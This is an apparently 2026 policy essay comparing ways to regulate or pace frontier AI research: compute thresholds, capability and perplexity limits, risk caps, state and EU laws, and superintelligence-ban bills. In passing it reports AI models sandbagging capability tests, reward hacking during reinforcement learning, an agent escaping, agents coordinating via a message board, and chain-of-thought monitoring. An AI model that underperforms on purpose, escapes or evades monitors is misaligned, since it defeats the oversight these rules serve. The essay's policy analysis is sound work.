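The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework Anthropic proposed in June, modelled on aviation, that would have required AI models to pass inspection before release. An agency could have blocked or withdrawn a dangerous model. The framework would have covered only developers that trained models with more than 10^25 operations and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. By November, Amodei wanted regulators to be able to block training as well.

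Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. A qualified agency could extend the period, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and the company could sell the new model in the meantime. How much the wait would slow research depends on how often a company produces a better model and how much each one helps. Suppose a better model arrives every 45 days. Under Anthropic's 14-day rule, researchers would keep using the previous model for two weeks and then switch. Under a 90-day rule, they would always be at least two models behind the newest, and under the AI Futures Project's nine-month lag, at least six.

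Researchers would lose little if each new model made them only slightly faster. But if each one doubled their speed, the 90-day rule would hold them to a quarter of the speed the newest model allowed, and the nine-month rule would hold them to a sixty-fourth. Amodei's version is therefore much weaker than the AI Futures Project's.

Zvi Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk assessments but thinks a determined company could probably game any requirement. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps a separate one, its Responsible Scaling Policy. He also worries that tests and audits would have no enforcement behind them.

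Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas. He would also keep ordinary liability, so a company that obeyed the new rules could still lose a lawsuit if it had been careless. Shavell's work supports combining regulation with liability.

### Rules that an inspector could check

The AI Futures Project gave more thought to enforcement. It suggests adopting its four options roughly from easiest to hardest. A pause would come first because it needs little preparation. Under a pause, a company would have to spend all its compute on outside customers, so an auditor would only have to look for compute that went elsewhere. The government could then move either to compute floors for customers and safety research or to the nine-month lag. The risk cap would come last, once there were enough competent assessors to run it.

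A company could evade the customer floor by selling compute to a friendly firm, which would use it to generate training data and send the data back. The group would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on their customers' data. For the safety floor, it would make companies publish their results and most of their code. A company that used safety-floor compute to make its models more capable would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its rivals, so inspectors would no longer need to decide which research counts as safety.

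Publication could make the research less useful, though. Researchers might keep the company's best code out of their experiments for fear of leaking it, and would then learn less about the models that matter. The group would let companies keep some secrets, such as a model's architecture. It would also start the floor at about 5 percent, low enough that misusing all of it would do little harm.

To enforce the lag, auditors would have to inspect a model's activity and decide whether it was helping with AI research. The group forecasts that progress would be faster under the lag than under the compute floors while models are weaker, and slower once they are stronger. The group prefers to have the extra time late, when AI can help with safety research. Gan's model supports that preference only if the safety research works.

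Unlike a compute floor, a risk cap would give companies a reason to withdraw a misbehaving model or choose a safer but less efficient design. But a risk cap also depends on assessors' judgement, so a government could use it to punish a company it disliked. Compute floors apply to everyone equally, and cheating on them is easier to prove. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, similarly complained that Amodei's plan doesn't cover how to keep the regulator honest.

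The group believes the US government could already order some kinds of pacing, though others might need an act of Congress. Its members disagree about whether to start aggressively now or wait until AI can fully automate coding, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They all support a moderate-scale trial.

### What developers must already do

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. Developers must also send summaries to the state of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. So California can learn something about unreleased models, but it can't stop companies from building them.

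SB 53 can restrain research indirectly in one way. A developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million, so any promise to pause in the framework has some legal force. But the developer writes the framework and may weaken it later, as long as it publishes the change with a justification.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and from 2028 will also require annual independent audits, the first such requirement in a state law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits may show that a company has ignored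 its own safety plan, but the three laws are still transparency measures, as The Decoder described them when they were bills.

Federal policy relies mostly on cooperation. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The Standard reports that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models. But that summer the government delayed Anthropic's models using export controls, which Congress didn't write for AI safety.

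The European Commission has a more direct power under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act. It can require the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious systemic risk, and it can restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn or recalled. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the European market, so the Commission would probably have had no power over the internal prototype that led the July attack.

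| Measure | Effect on training and research | Effect on release | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Stops training and changes above the threshold, then requires a charter; bans superintelligence permanently | Stops new releases, then requires approval | In committee in both chambers since September 2026 |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | No direct limit, but freezes data centres | None until Congress passes further laws | In Senate committee since March 2026 |
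| FRONTIER Act | Lets the commerce secretary suspend development in an emergency | Lets the government step in over catastrophic risk | Introduced July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None | None, but developers must be able to shut models down | Introduced July 2026 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | None, but developers must submit to tests | Forbidden to developers that don't take part | In Senate committee since September 2025 |
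| Amodei's principles | Regulators could block training; 60- to 90-day wait before research use | Regulators could block it | Outline, November 2026 |
| AI Futures Project's options | Pause, compute floors, nine-month lag or risk cap | No direct limit, except possibly under the risk cap | Proposal, August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure only | Disclosure only | In force since January 2026 |
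| New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure only | Disclosure only | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Disclosure, with audits from 2028 | Disclosure, with audits from 2028 | Takes effect January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Exempts work before a model reaches the market | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | In force |

Any federal bill in the table that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Democrats will control the next Congress, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors of the superintelligence ban, wants the party to put the ban and the pause at the top of its agenda on the first day.

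## Where can a law draw the line?

A company whose managers could go to prison needs to know in advance what the law forbids. A restriction therefore needs a test that courts and engineers would apply in the same way. Lawmakers could base the test on training compute, what a model can do, experts' judgment of how dangerous the work is, or the subject of the research.

| Test | What someone must observe | How a developer could game it | What it wrongly covers | What it misses |
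|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations during training | Divide the work among several models, or copy from a larger one | Large but harmless models | Small models that use better methods or run for longer |
| Measured capability | Scores on agreed tests | Train the model to score badly | Models that do well on tests but are safe | Dangers that nobody thought to test for |
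| Assessed risk | Experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe | Lobby or mislead the assessors | Safe projects that worry cautious assessors | Dangers that the assessors overlook |
| Type of research | What staff and AI agents are working on | Describe the work as something else | Ordinary mathematics and software | Secret research |

### Counting operations

Compute is the easiest of these to observe. Engineers can estimate it before a training run by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the running time, and an inspector can later check the estimate against the logs. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) see no technological obstacle to compute thresholds, but think that capability thresholds and definitions of forbidden research still need significant work.

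*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) argues that governments should be able to pause AI worldwide. It favors a limit on compute because a regulator can apply it before anyone has built the dangerous model, but it acknowledges that compute measures danger only indirectly. A weather model that used 10^25 operations would apparently count as advanced AI under the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill, even though it couldn't deceive anyone. Barnett would permit some training in narrow, safe fields, but inspectors would then have to check what the chips were computing as well as how much.

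The greater problem is that the same number of operations buys more capability each year. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. If a capability takes C operations today and the legal limit is L, developers can reach it within the limit after

$$t = \frac{\ln(C/L)}{\ln g}$$

years, where g is the yearly fall. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would need only 10^25 after 2.1 years at the low rate and after about 7 months at the high one. The bills in Congress differ by exactly this factor. The Sanders–Casar threshold is 10^25, while the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, in the text from the U.S. Congress, starts at 10^26. So choosing the stricter number gains somewhere between seven months and two years.

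### What an annual adjustment can repair

Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year. To keep the permitted capability constant, the department would have to divide the threshold by g each time. The table shows the results, starting from a threshold of 10^25. The last column assumes a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly the speed of a good data-centre chip from 2023.

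| Yearly fall in compute needed | Threshold after one year | Threshold after three years | Time one chip would take to reach the three-year threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 29 years |
| 10-fold | 10^24 | 10^22 | 9.5 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^19 | 32 hours |

At the low rate, the adjustment works for several years. The limit would still be far above what a person could do at home, and the department would watch companies and a few well-equipped universities. At the high rate, it would have to police anyone who ran one good chip for a weekend. Barnett expects compute limits to become unworkable at about that point, and Barnett and colleagues give monitoring of consumer hardware their lowest rating for readiness. However, three years at 60-fold is an extreme assumption. A pause might also slow the fall, because researchers couldn't test new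 methods on the largest models, but nobody knows by how much.

The department also has to guess g. If it assumed 3 when the truth was 60, the threshold would be 20 times too high after one year and 400 times too high after two. If it made the opposite mistake, the threshold would be too low by the same factors. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest correcting such errors by testing models on a broad set of tasks and lowering the threshold when one reaches a given score with less compute than the previous record. They would add a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. This is sensible, but the compute threshold would still depend on capability tests, and a developer that wanted a high threshold would have a reason to hide how efficient its new model was.

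Even a department that guessed the rate correctly would adjust the threshold too late. On the day before each annual adjustment, developers could legally build models that would have taken 3 or 60 times the permitted compute a year earlier, depending on the rate. Quarterly adjustments would cut the higher figure to about 2.8, but a large training run takes months, and a new threshold could make it unlawful halfway through. Adjusting the threshold also can't recall a model whose weights somebody has already published.

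Laws and bills also differ in how freely officials can change the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the European Commission can update the thresholds in the EU's AI Act without a full vote of Parliament. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it, according to Congress Docket, which summarises bills. If approval took seven months, the threshold would already have lost nine-tenths of its force at the high rate of progress. The Sanders–Casar bill avoids that delay, but it isn't obvious who would adjust the threshold if the Senate refused to confirm a secretary.

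### What the count leaves out

Engineers could disagree about what to include in "operations used in training". For example, the attempts that a model makes during reinforcement learning are inference, even though they happen during training. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model gets much of the large one's ability, but unless the law says otherwise, the small model's total doesn't include the large one's compute. A company could also train two specialised models with 9 × 10^24 operations each and have them work together. Neither would reach 10^25, though their combined total would be almost twice that.

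Inference scaling gets around the threshold completely. Models that reason before they answer do better when they run for longer, and the threshold doesn't count computation done after training. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 2 × 10^11 operations for each token (a word or part of a word) that it reads or writes. Reasoning about a hard problem for a million tokens therefore takes about 2 × 10^17 operations, or one fifty-millionth of 10^25. A user could run a thousand such attempts and keep the best without changing the model's legal status. Barnett argues that if dangerous results require an enormous amount of running time, people could get it only from large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. If less running time is enough, the government would have to monitor inference too.

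Distributed training makes illegal runs harder to detect. A company that spreads 10^25 operations over twenty sites breaks the law just as it would at one site. But inspectors find illegal runs by looking for large clusters, and none of the twenty may be large enough to attract attention. Some proposals therefore also limit the speed of a cluster, for example to 10^20 operations a second. A cluster that fast would reach 10^25 operations in about 28 hours. Barnett mentions capping the memory of unmonitored clusters as another possible remedy, since a large model has to fit in memory while it trains. Finding the sites would depend mostly on monitoring chips.

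### Measuring what a model can do

A limit on capability addresses what people fear more directly than a limit on compute, and it doesn't weaken as algorithms improve. The AI Futures Project suggests measuring capability with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. The project would focus the measure on risky abilities, such as automating AI research, and keep some tests private so that developers couldn't prepare for them.

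Two competent engineers can get different test scores from the same model, depending on how long they let it reason, which tools they give it and how many attempts they allow. A law that set a limit on scores would have to specify all three, and a model that stayed under the limit with an hour to reason might exceed it with a week.

A legal limit would also give companies a reason to want low test scores. Developers have always wanted high scores, so testers have had most practice at spotting inflated ones. Under a limit, a company might train its model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this. They could fine-tune the model on AI research tasks, because a model with a hidden ability should need much less training to show it than a model without that ability. They could also have AI auditors search the company's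 work for signs that it had trained the model to underperform. But the Sanders–Casar pause would forbid companies to fine-tune models above the threshold, so without an exemption it would outlaw one of the better ways to test what those models can do.

Timing is harder to fix. A company can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so it can't be sure before a training run whether the result will be legal. It could test the model at intervals and stop when it came close to the limit, but the model's ability may jump past the limit between tests, leaving weights that someone could steal. Capability limits are therefore better suited to deciding what a company may do with a model than whether it may train one. They also cover only the abilities that someone thought to test, so no score on OpenAI's July hacking test would have revealed that the agents could organise themselves through a message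 board.

The AI Futures Project avoids scores where it can. For the rule about which models may help with AI research, it considered a limit on the capabilities index but chose the model's age instead, because a date is simpler. Developers could game a date too, by declaring a model finished in January and calling any later changes updates.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI has proposed a capability limit based partly on a number that developers can calculate for any language model. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He gave neither a first limit nor a starting date, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expanded on the idea, calling for limits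 on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safeguards improved and people became more capable, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

The suggested yardstick is perplexity, alongside other tests. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company calls it the closest thing it has to a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Someone shows the model a passage one token at a time and records the probability p that it gave to each token that really came next. Over N tokens,

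$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a legal limit would set a minimum perplexity.

Perplexity has advantages over an exam. It changes smoothly during training, and developers can forecast it fairly well from the planned compute, so a company would have a good idea before a run whether the model would break the limit. A perplexity limit also accounts for improvements in algorithms, which a compute threshold doesn't.

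But perplexity scores are comparable only when they are measured on the same text and in the same units. Suppose two models give a 1,000-character passage the same probability, 1 in 2^500, but one model's software divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 200. The first has a perplexity of 4 and the second 5.7, though they predict the passage equally well. Measuring per character solves this. The text also has to be new or secret, because a model that has memorised it will look better than it is. Altman and Brockman want to limit how far a model exceeds human ability, but perplexity doesn't measure that, because even small language models predict the next token better than people do.

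A more serious problem is that perplexity mainly reflects what a model learned in pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at finishing tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a company that had reached the perplexity limit could keep improving its models that way. Models also learn to cheat for high scores during reinforcement learning, and an OpenAI agent escaped during this phase in September. A limit on perplexity alone might therefore shift effort into the part of training that has caused some of the worst trouble. Altman and Brockman also want other tests, but the law would then depend mostly on those, and they would have the weaknesses that all capability tests share.

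The safeguards are even vaguer. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that he didn't specify how anyone would measure success or who would verify it. This is a reasonable basis for talks between companies, but a court couldn't apply it.

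### Estimating the danger directly

Compute and capability matter only because they may lead to harm, so the AI Futures Project would ideally regulate the risk itself. Under its risk cap, the government would average outside assessors' risk estimates, using the same weights for every company.

This test can account for things the others ignore. Two companies may have equally capable models, but one may have a tested plan for what to do if its next model is stronger than expected or if a model tries to take over its data centre. A good assessor would give that company a lower figure because of the plan, but its capability score would stay the same.

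Experience cannot show whether the figure was right. If the true risk is 1 percent a month, the group's illustrative ceiling, a company has an 89 percent chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe. If it is 2 percent, the chance is still 78 percent. A clean record is therefore very weak evidence that the company complied.

The weight given to each assessor can also decide whether a company must stop. Suppose one assessor puts the monthly risk at 0.5 percent and another at 3 percent. With equal weights, the average is 1.75 percent and the company must stop. If the first assessor gets nine-tenths of the weight, the average is 0.75 percent and it may continue. Experts disagree about AI risk by much more than this. A court could check that the assessors had followed the procedure and had no conflict of interest, but it couldn't determine which of them was right. The group acknowledges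 that companies would press assessors to find their models safe, and that a process designed to keep near-term risk low might not encourage long-term safety research.

### Naming the forbidden research

Because better algorithms make every compute threshold less effective, Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research if they wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months. Ideally these would cover only work that makes AI more capable in general. Barnett leaves the exact scope open, and it is hard to see where the line would fall. An engineer who halves the arithmetic needed to run a model lowers customers' bills, but may also make the next model cheaper to train. A better method for solving large optimisation problems could do the same, even if its inventor never thought about AI. It is also hard to separate safety research from capability research.

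To apply a rule like this, an inspector has to know what people are working on. Barnett suggests keeping track of researchers and interviewing them regularly, which is feasible because fairly few people can advance the frontier. Those researchers could move to a country that doesn't cooperate, though a secret government project would have trouble recruiting them unnoticed. The method fails if AI agents do the research, since a company could then make progress with hardly any people to interview.

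Barnett and colleagues list another option: developers could instruct their models to refuse to help with such research. They see no technological obstacle to writing the instruction. But the model would face the same problem of sorting permitted requests from forbidden ones, and anyone with a copy of the weights could train the model to stop refusing.

### From "match" to "exceed"

Superintelligence is a capability test with no scores attached, and the sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act changed its wording within three weeks.

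| Text | Compared with people, the AI | Breadth | Systems that almost qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-page summary, 3 September | Matches or exceeds them | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | Includes any that "can easily be modified" to qualify |
| Press release, 3 September | Surpasses them | Not stated | Not mentioned |
| Press release, 23 September | Exceeds them | "Most domains" | Not mentioned |
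| House bill, as The Standard reports it | Surpasses them | Most fields | Also restricts systems that could help to create superintelligence |

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) also describes the introduced bill as covering AI that exceeds human cognitive ability. The change may have been less deliberate than it looks, because the 3 September press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office already used "surpass", and the summary that accompanied it may have been carelessly worded.

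The summary's wording was very broad. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted, and welcomed customers to the "AGI era". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI about as capable as people. A prosecutor who had to prove that Astra matched human performance across a broad range of tasks could have cited OpenAI's advertising as evidence.

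On its own, the later definition would allow three kinds of AI system. The first matches human experts at everything without surpassing them at anything, and it would be legal even if a company ran a million copies. The second is far better than any person at programming, mathematics and biology but worse in most other fields. The third needs only a little extra training to meet the definition, though another part of the bill might cover it.

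Whether an AI outperforms people in "most domains" also depends on how a regulator counts domains. Suppose an AI beats people in 5 out of 10 fields, including mathematics and programming, which is not most of them. If the regulator divides each of those two subjects into three, the same AI beats people in 9 out of 14 and counts as a superintelligence. The reported wording also doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average person, the best expert or a team of experts. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's definition of superintelligence mentions long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman performance, and engineers can at least measure how long a system operates autonomously.

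The bill's alternative test, whether an AI could destroy or disempower humanity, avoids this counting problem, but nobody can check the answer by experiment. The answer also depends on the world around the model. The same model might be able to take over badly defended computer systems this year but fail against better defences next year.

The bill's list of precursors makes the gap left by "exceed" smaller in practice than it seems. The bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of them, including inside a company. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason that opposes the bill, says the text supports Casar's statement that the bill bans models with these traits.

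The first precursor is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. An AI that equalled human experts at everything would equal them at AI research, so the bill would ban it anyway. "Greatly accelerate" also covers models that only assist human researchers, though Casar had spoken of AI developing new AI "instead of humans". The press release of 23 September said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by the sponsors' account the bill would ban models that people use today. That is hard to reconcile with Casar's promise that nobody would take away ChatGPT.

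If Congress removed the precursors to save ChatGPT, the difference between "match" and "exceed" would matter a great deal. Casar may instead try to pass the first precursor without the rest. In November he said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement should be a priority in the new Congress, and pointed to the September bill when asked how the ban would work. But that bill uses the term only once and never defines it, Reason reports. A skinny bill would have to specify how much help from AI is too much. In November, METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with research. A court would need similar evidence, and would then have to decide whether twice as fast counts as "greatly".

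## Can legislation keep up with a technology that changes within months?

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in controlling new technology. At first people can change a technology easily, but they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they do, so much depends on the technology that controlling it has become slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can correct cheaply. He also thought that many small installations left society freer to change course than a few very large, specialised ones. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, write that later researchers often cite the dilemma but neglect many of his remedies, such as keeping several technical options open.

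Frontier AI depends on very large, specialised installations. Collingridge's reasoning implies that this is a worry, because society finds it hard to abandon something that cost so much to build. But Barnett's work on inspections suggests that concentrating AI in these installations also makes it easier to stop.

Governments have done better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, finds that over about forty years industrial democracies brought many risks under control late but successfully. For example, millions of polluting cars were on the road before cleanup began. According to the article, late correction succeeds only if the damage doesn't bring sudden collapse or become irreversible. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation couldn't rely on it, so they built in several layers of protection. It helped that competent organisations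 ran the equipment. Competent companies run frontier AI too, but AI fits one of the article's descriptions of a hard case, a technology whose capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined.

Law is also hard to change, so legal scholars worry about regulatory lag, or the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, warned against writing 20-year statutes for technology that nobody understands yet, because they would be "obsolete in six months" (ASU News, *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, 2018). Wallach and Marchant conclude that traditional methods will produce either no regulation or bad regulation.

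An American food law shows how long bad regulation can last. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Scientists later came to think at least half of all chemicals might cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts ruled that only Congress could change the law, and Congress didn't loosen it until 1996.

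### Five years of the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, rather than the models behind them. Its 108 pages contained the word "chatbot" once, Coulter and Mukherjee report in *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*. ChatGPT was released nineteen months after the proposal and exposed what Dragos Tudorache, a member of the European Parliament, called a "blind spot", according to Deccan Herald's *How nations are losing a global race to tackle AI's harms*.

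| Date | Step | OpenAI's newest main series |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3 |
| June 2023 | Parliament proposes rules for general-purpose models | GPT-4 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the final version | GPT-4 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | GPT-4 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | GPT-4 (GPT-5 followed five days later) |
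| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | GPT-5 (GPT-6 followed a month later) |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for most high-risk uses begin, 16 months late | Not yet known |

OpenAI released three generations of models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5, between the proposal and the day the Commission could enforce rules on such models. Anthropic, founded in the year of the proposal, released the first five generations of Claude in the same period.

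Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, disputes the usual story that ChatGPT caught lawmakers unprepared. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which was among those who pointed out the draft's gap on general-purpose models in August 2021. The Slovenian presidency of the Council suggested treating these models separately that November, a year before ChatGPT. The Berkman Klein Center (2023) saw an advantage in the slow procedure, since Parliament was still deliberating when ChatGPT came out and could add what was missing.

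This is a fair defence of the lawmakers, but they were lucky that the Act wasn't law yet, which made the gap easier to fill. If they had finished in the summer of 2022, they would have had to amend the Act.

The first substantive amendment to the EU AI Act took about eight months from proposal to entry into force. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit assessment, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* attributes the postponement partly to a lack of technical standards telling companies how to comply. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025. Parliament passed it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according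 to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The EU's rules for high-risk AI will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. That is more than six years after the Commission proposed them in its original draft, while the rules that lawmakers added to the draft later already apply.

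### How fast the models are improving

The amendment took eight months, which is quick for the EU but slow compared with AI progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a web forum post, discusses METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks would take a skilled person. For recent models, this length was doubling about every 3.5 months. At that rate, it would grow almost fivefold in eight months, though the measure covers only coding tasks.

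METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, covered a broader set of abilities. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate from benchmark scores alone was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

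The EU took about 38 months to get from Parliament's position on general-purpose models to enforceable rules. If AI kept improving at twice the earlier rate and another law took as long, AI would make more progress in that time than it previously made in six years. The equivalent would be about four years of earlier progress at 1.3 times the rate, and nine and a half years at 3 times.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, so officials who watched only compute would have missed the acceleration.

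They would also have missed much of it if they had watched only the models on sale. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, judging by public models alone, one could still argue that the pace hadn't changed apart from a single jump. The company's own account wasn't a safe guide either. In an August risk report, Anthropic said that it didn't yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR later found that the public version of the report understated the acceleration, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

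The estimate has several weaknesses. It covers one company, and the benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check. Progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public has to trust METR's judgement.

### When early law is wrong law

Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that legislators usually make mistakes when they act early and write rules broad enough for whatever comes, as they may be tempted to do if they can't keep up. Legislators in a hurry get the details wrong, and the mistakes last because companies reorganise around the rules and some people come to depend on them. For example, California's flammability rule for furniture became in effect a national standard and spread flame-retardant chemicals that may be toxic. People understood the health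 effects only later.

Opponents of restriction can also point to GPT-2, a language model whose full version OpenAI withheld in February 2019 because it feared fake news, impersonation and spam. A column in The Blaze (2026) uses the episode to argue for more scrutiny of present warnings from Amodei, who was OpenAI's research director when it withheld the model. GPT-2 does look harmless now. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes it as barely able to fumble through a coherent paragraph.

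If a legislature had shared OpenAI's fears about GPT-2, it might have banned models with more weights than the full version, which had about 1.5 billion. That law would have forbidden GPT-3 in 2020 and almost every important language model since. OpenAI could reverse its own decision to withhold the full GPT-2 without waiting for a legislature, and it published the model in November 2019.

The case is good evidence that experts can misjudge a model because it is new and impressive. It is less relevant to the warnings of 2026, which rest partly on what models have already done, such as breaking into Hugging Face. Experts have also underestimated models. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial one.

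In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei accepts much of the case against legislating early, at least for the past. He cites Collingridge and argues that detailed rules written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the most important risks. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws first. By June, Amodei supported compulsory testing but thought it was too early for the stricter controls that might suit something like nuclear material. Three months later, his view had changed and he was calling for a slower pace.

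Another argument for waiting is economic. The Dispatch's *The Best AI Law May Be One That Already Exists* borrows the idea of a real option from finance, where a company that postpones an investment keeps the right to make it later with better information. Legislators who postpone a law keep a similar right, so a new law should be worth at least as much as the flexibility they give up by passing it.

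This argument has the same form as the option-value argument for leaving wilderness undeveloped, except that the step treated as hard to reverse is passing a law rather than building on the land. Its conclusion depends on whether the law or the harm is harder to undo. Congress can repeal a bad law, even if it takes 38 years, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. The option to regulate later also has value only if the government will still be able to use it, and Barnett doubts that it will.

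Waiting looks reasonable for most AI law. If a hiring program discriminates or a chatbot gives bad legal advice, courts can compensate the victims and legislators can respond to what they learn. Dickinson and Frazier would rely mainly on courts for such cases. Waiting is not safe when the harm can't be undone, which is the kind of harm that worries people who want to restrict research.

### Laws against making laws

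Some opponents of early regulation want to require lawmakers to wait. In 2024 Adam Thierer of R Street, a centre-right think tank, proposed a "learning period" with no new general AI regulator, no licensing and no state rules that would break up the national market. In 2025 House Republicans went further and proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing almost any state or local AI law. The House passed it in May, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it.

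Lichfield (2025), in *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws*, pointed out that most state AI laws govern how people use AI, not how companies develop it. New Hampshire and Alabama, for example, had banned political campaigns from using deepfakes. Lichfield saw a case for Thierer's narrower moratorium, which would bar only state rules for developers. For everything else, he thought Congress would learn more from letting fifty states try different laws than from stopping them for a decade.

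A ten-year bar on AI laws has the same fault that its supporters find in those laws, because it is also a long-lived statute about a technology that nobody understands yet. If Congress had passed one in 2015, three years before the first GPT model, it would have stayed in force until 2025, two years after the release of GPT-4.

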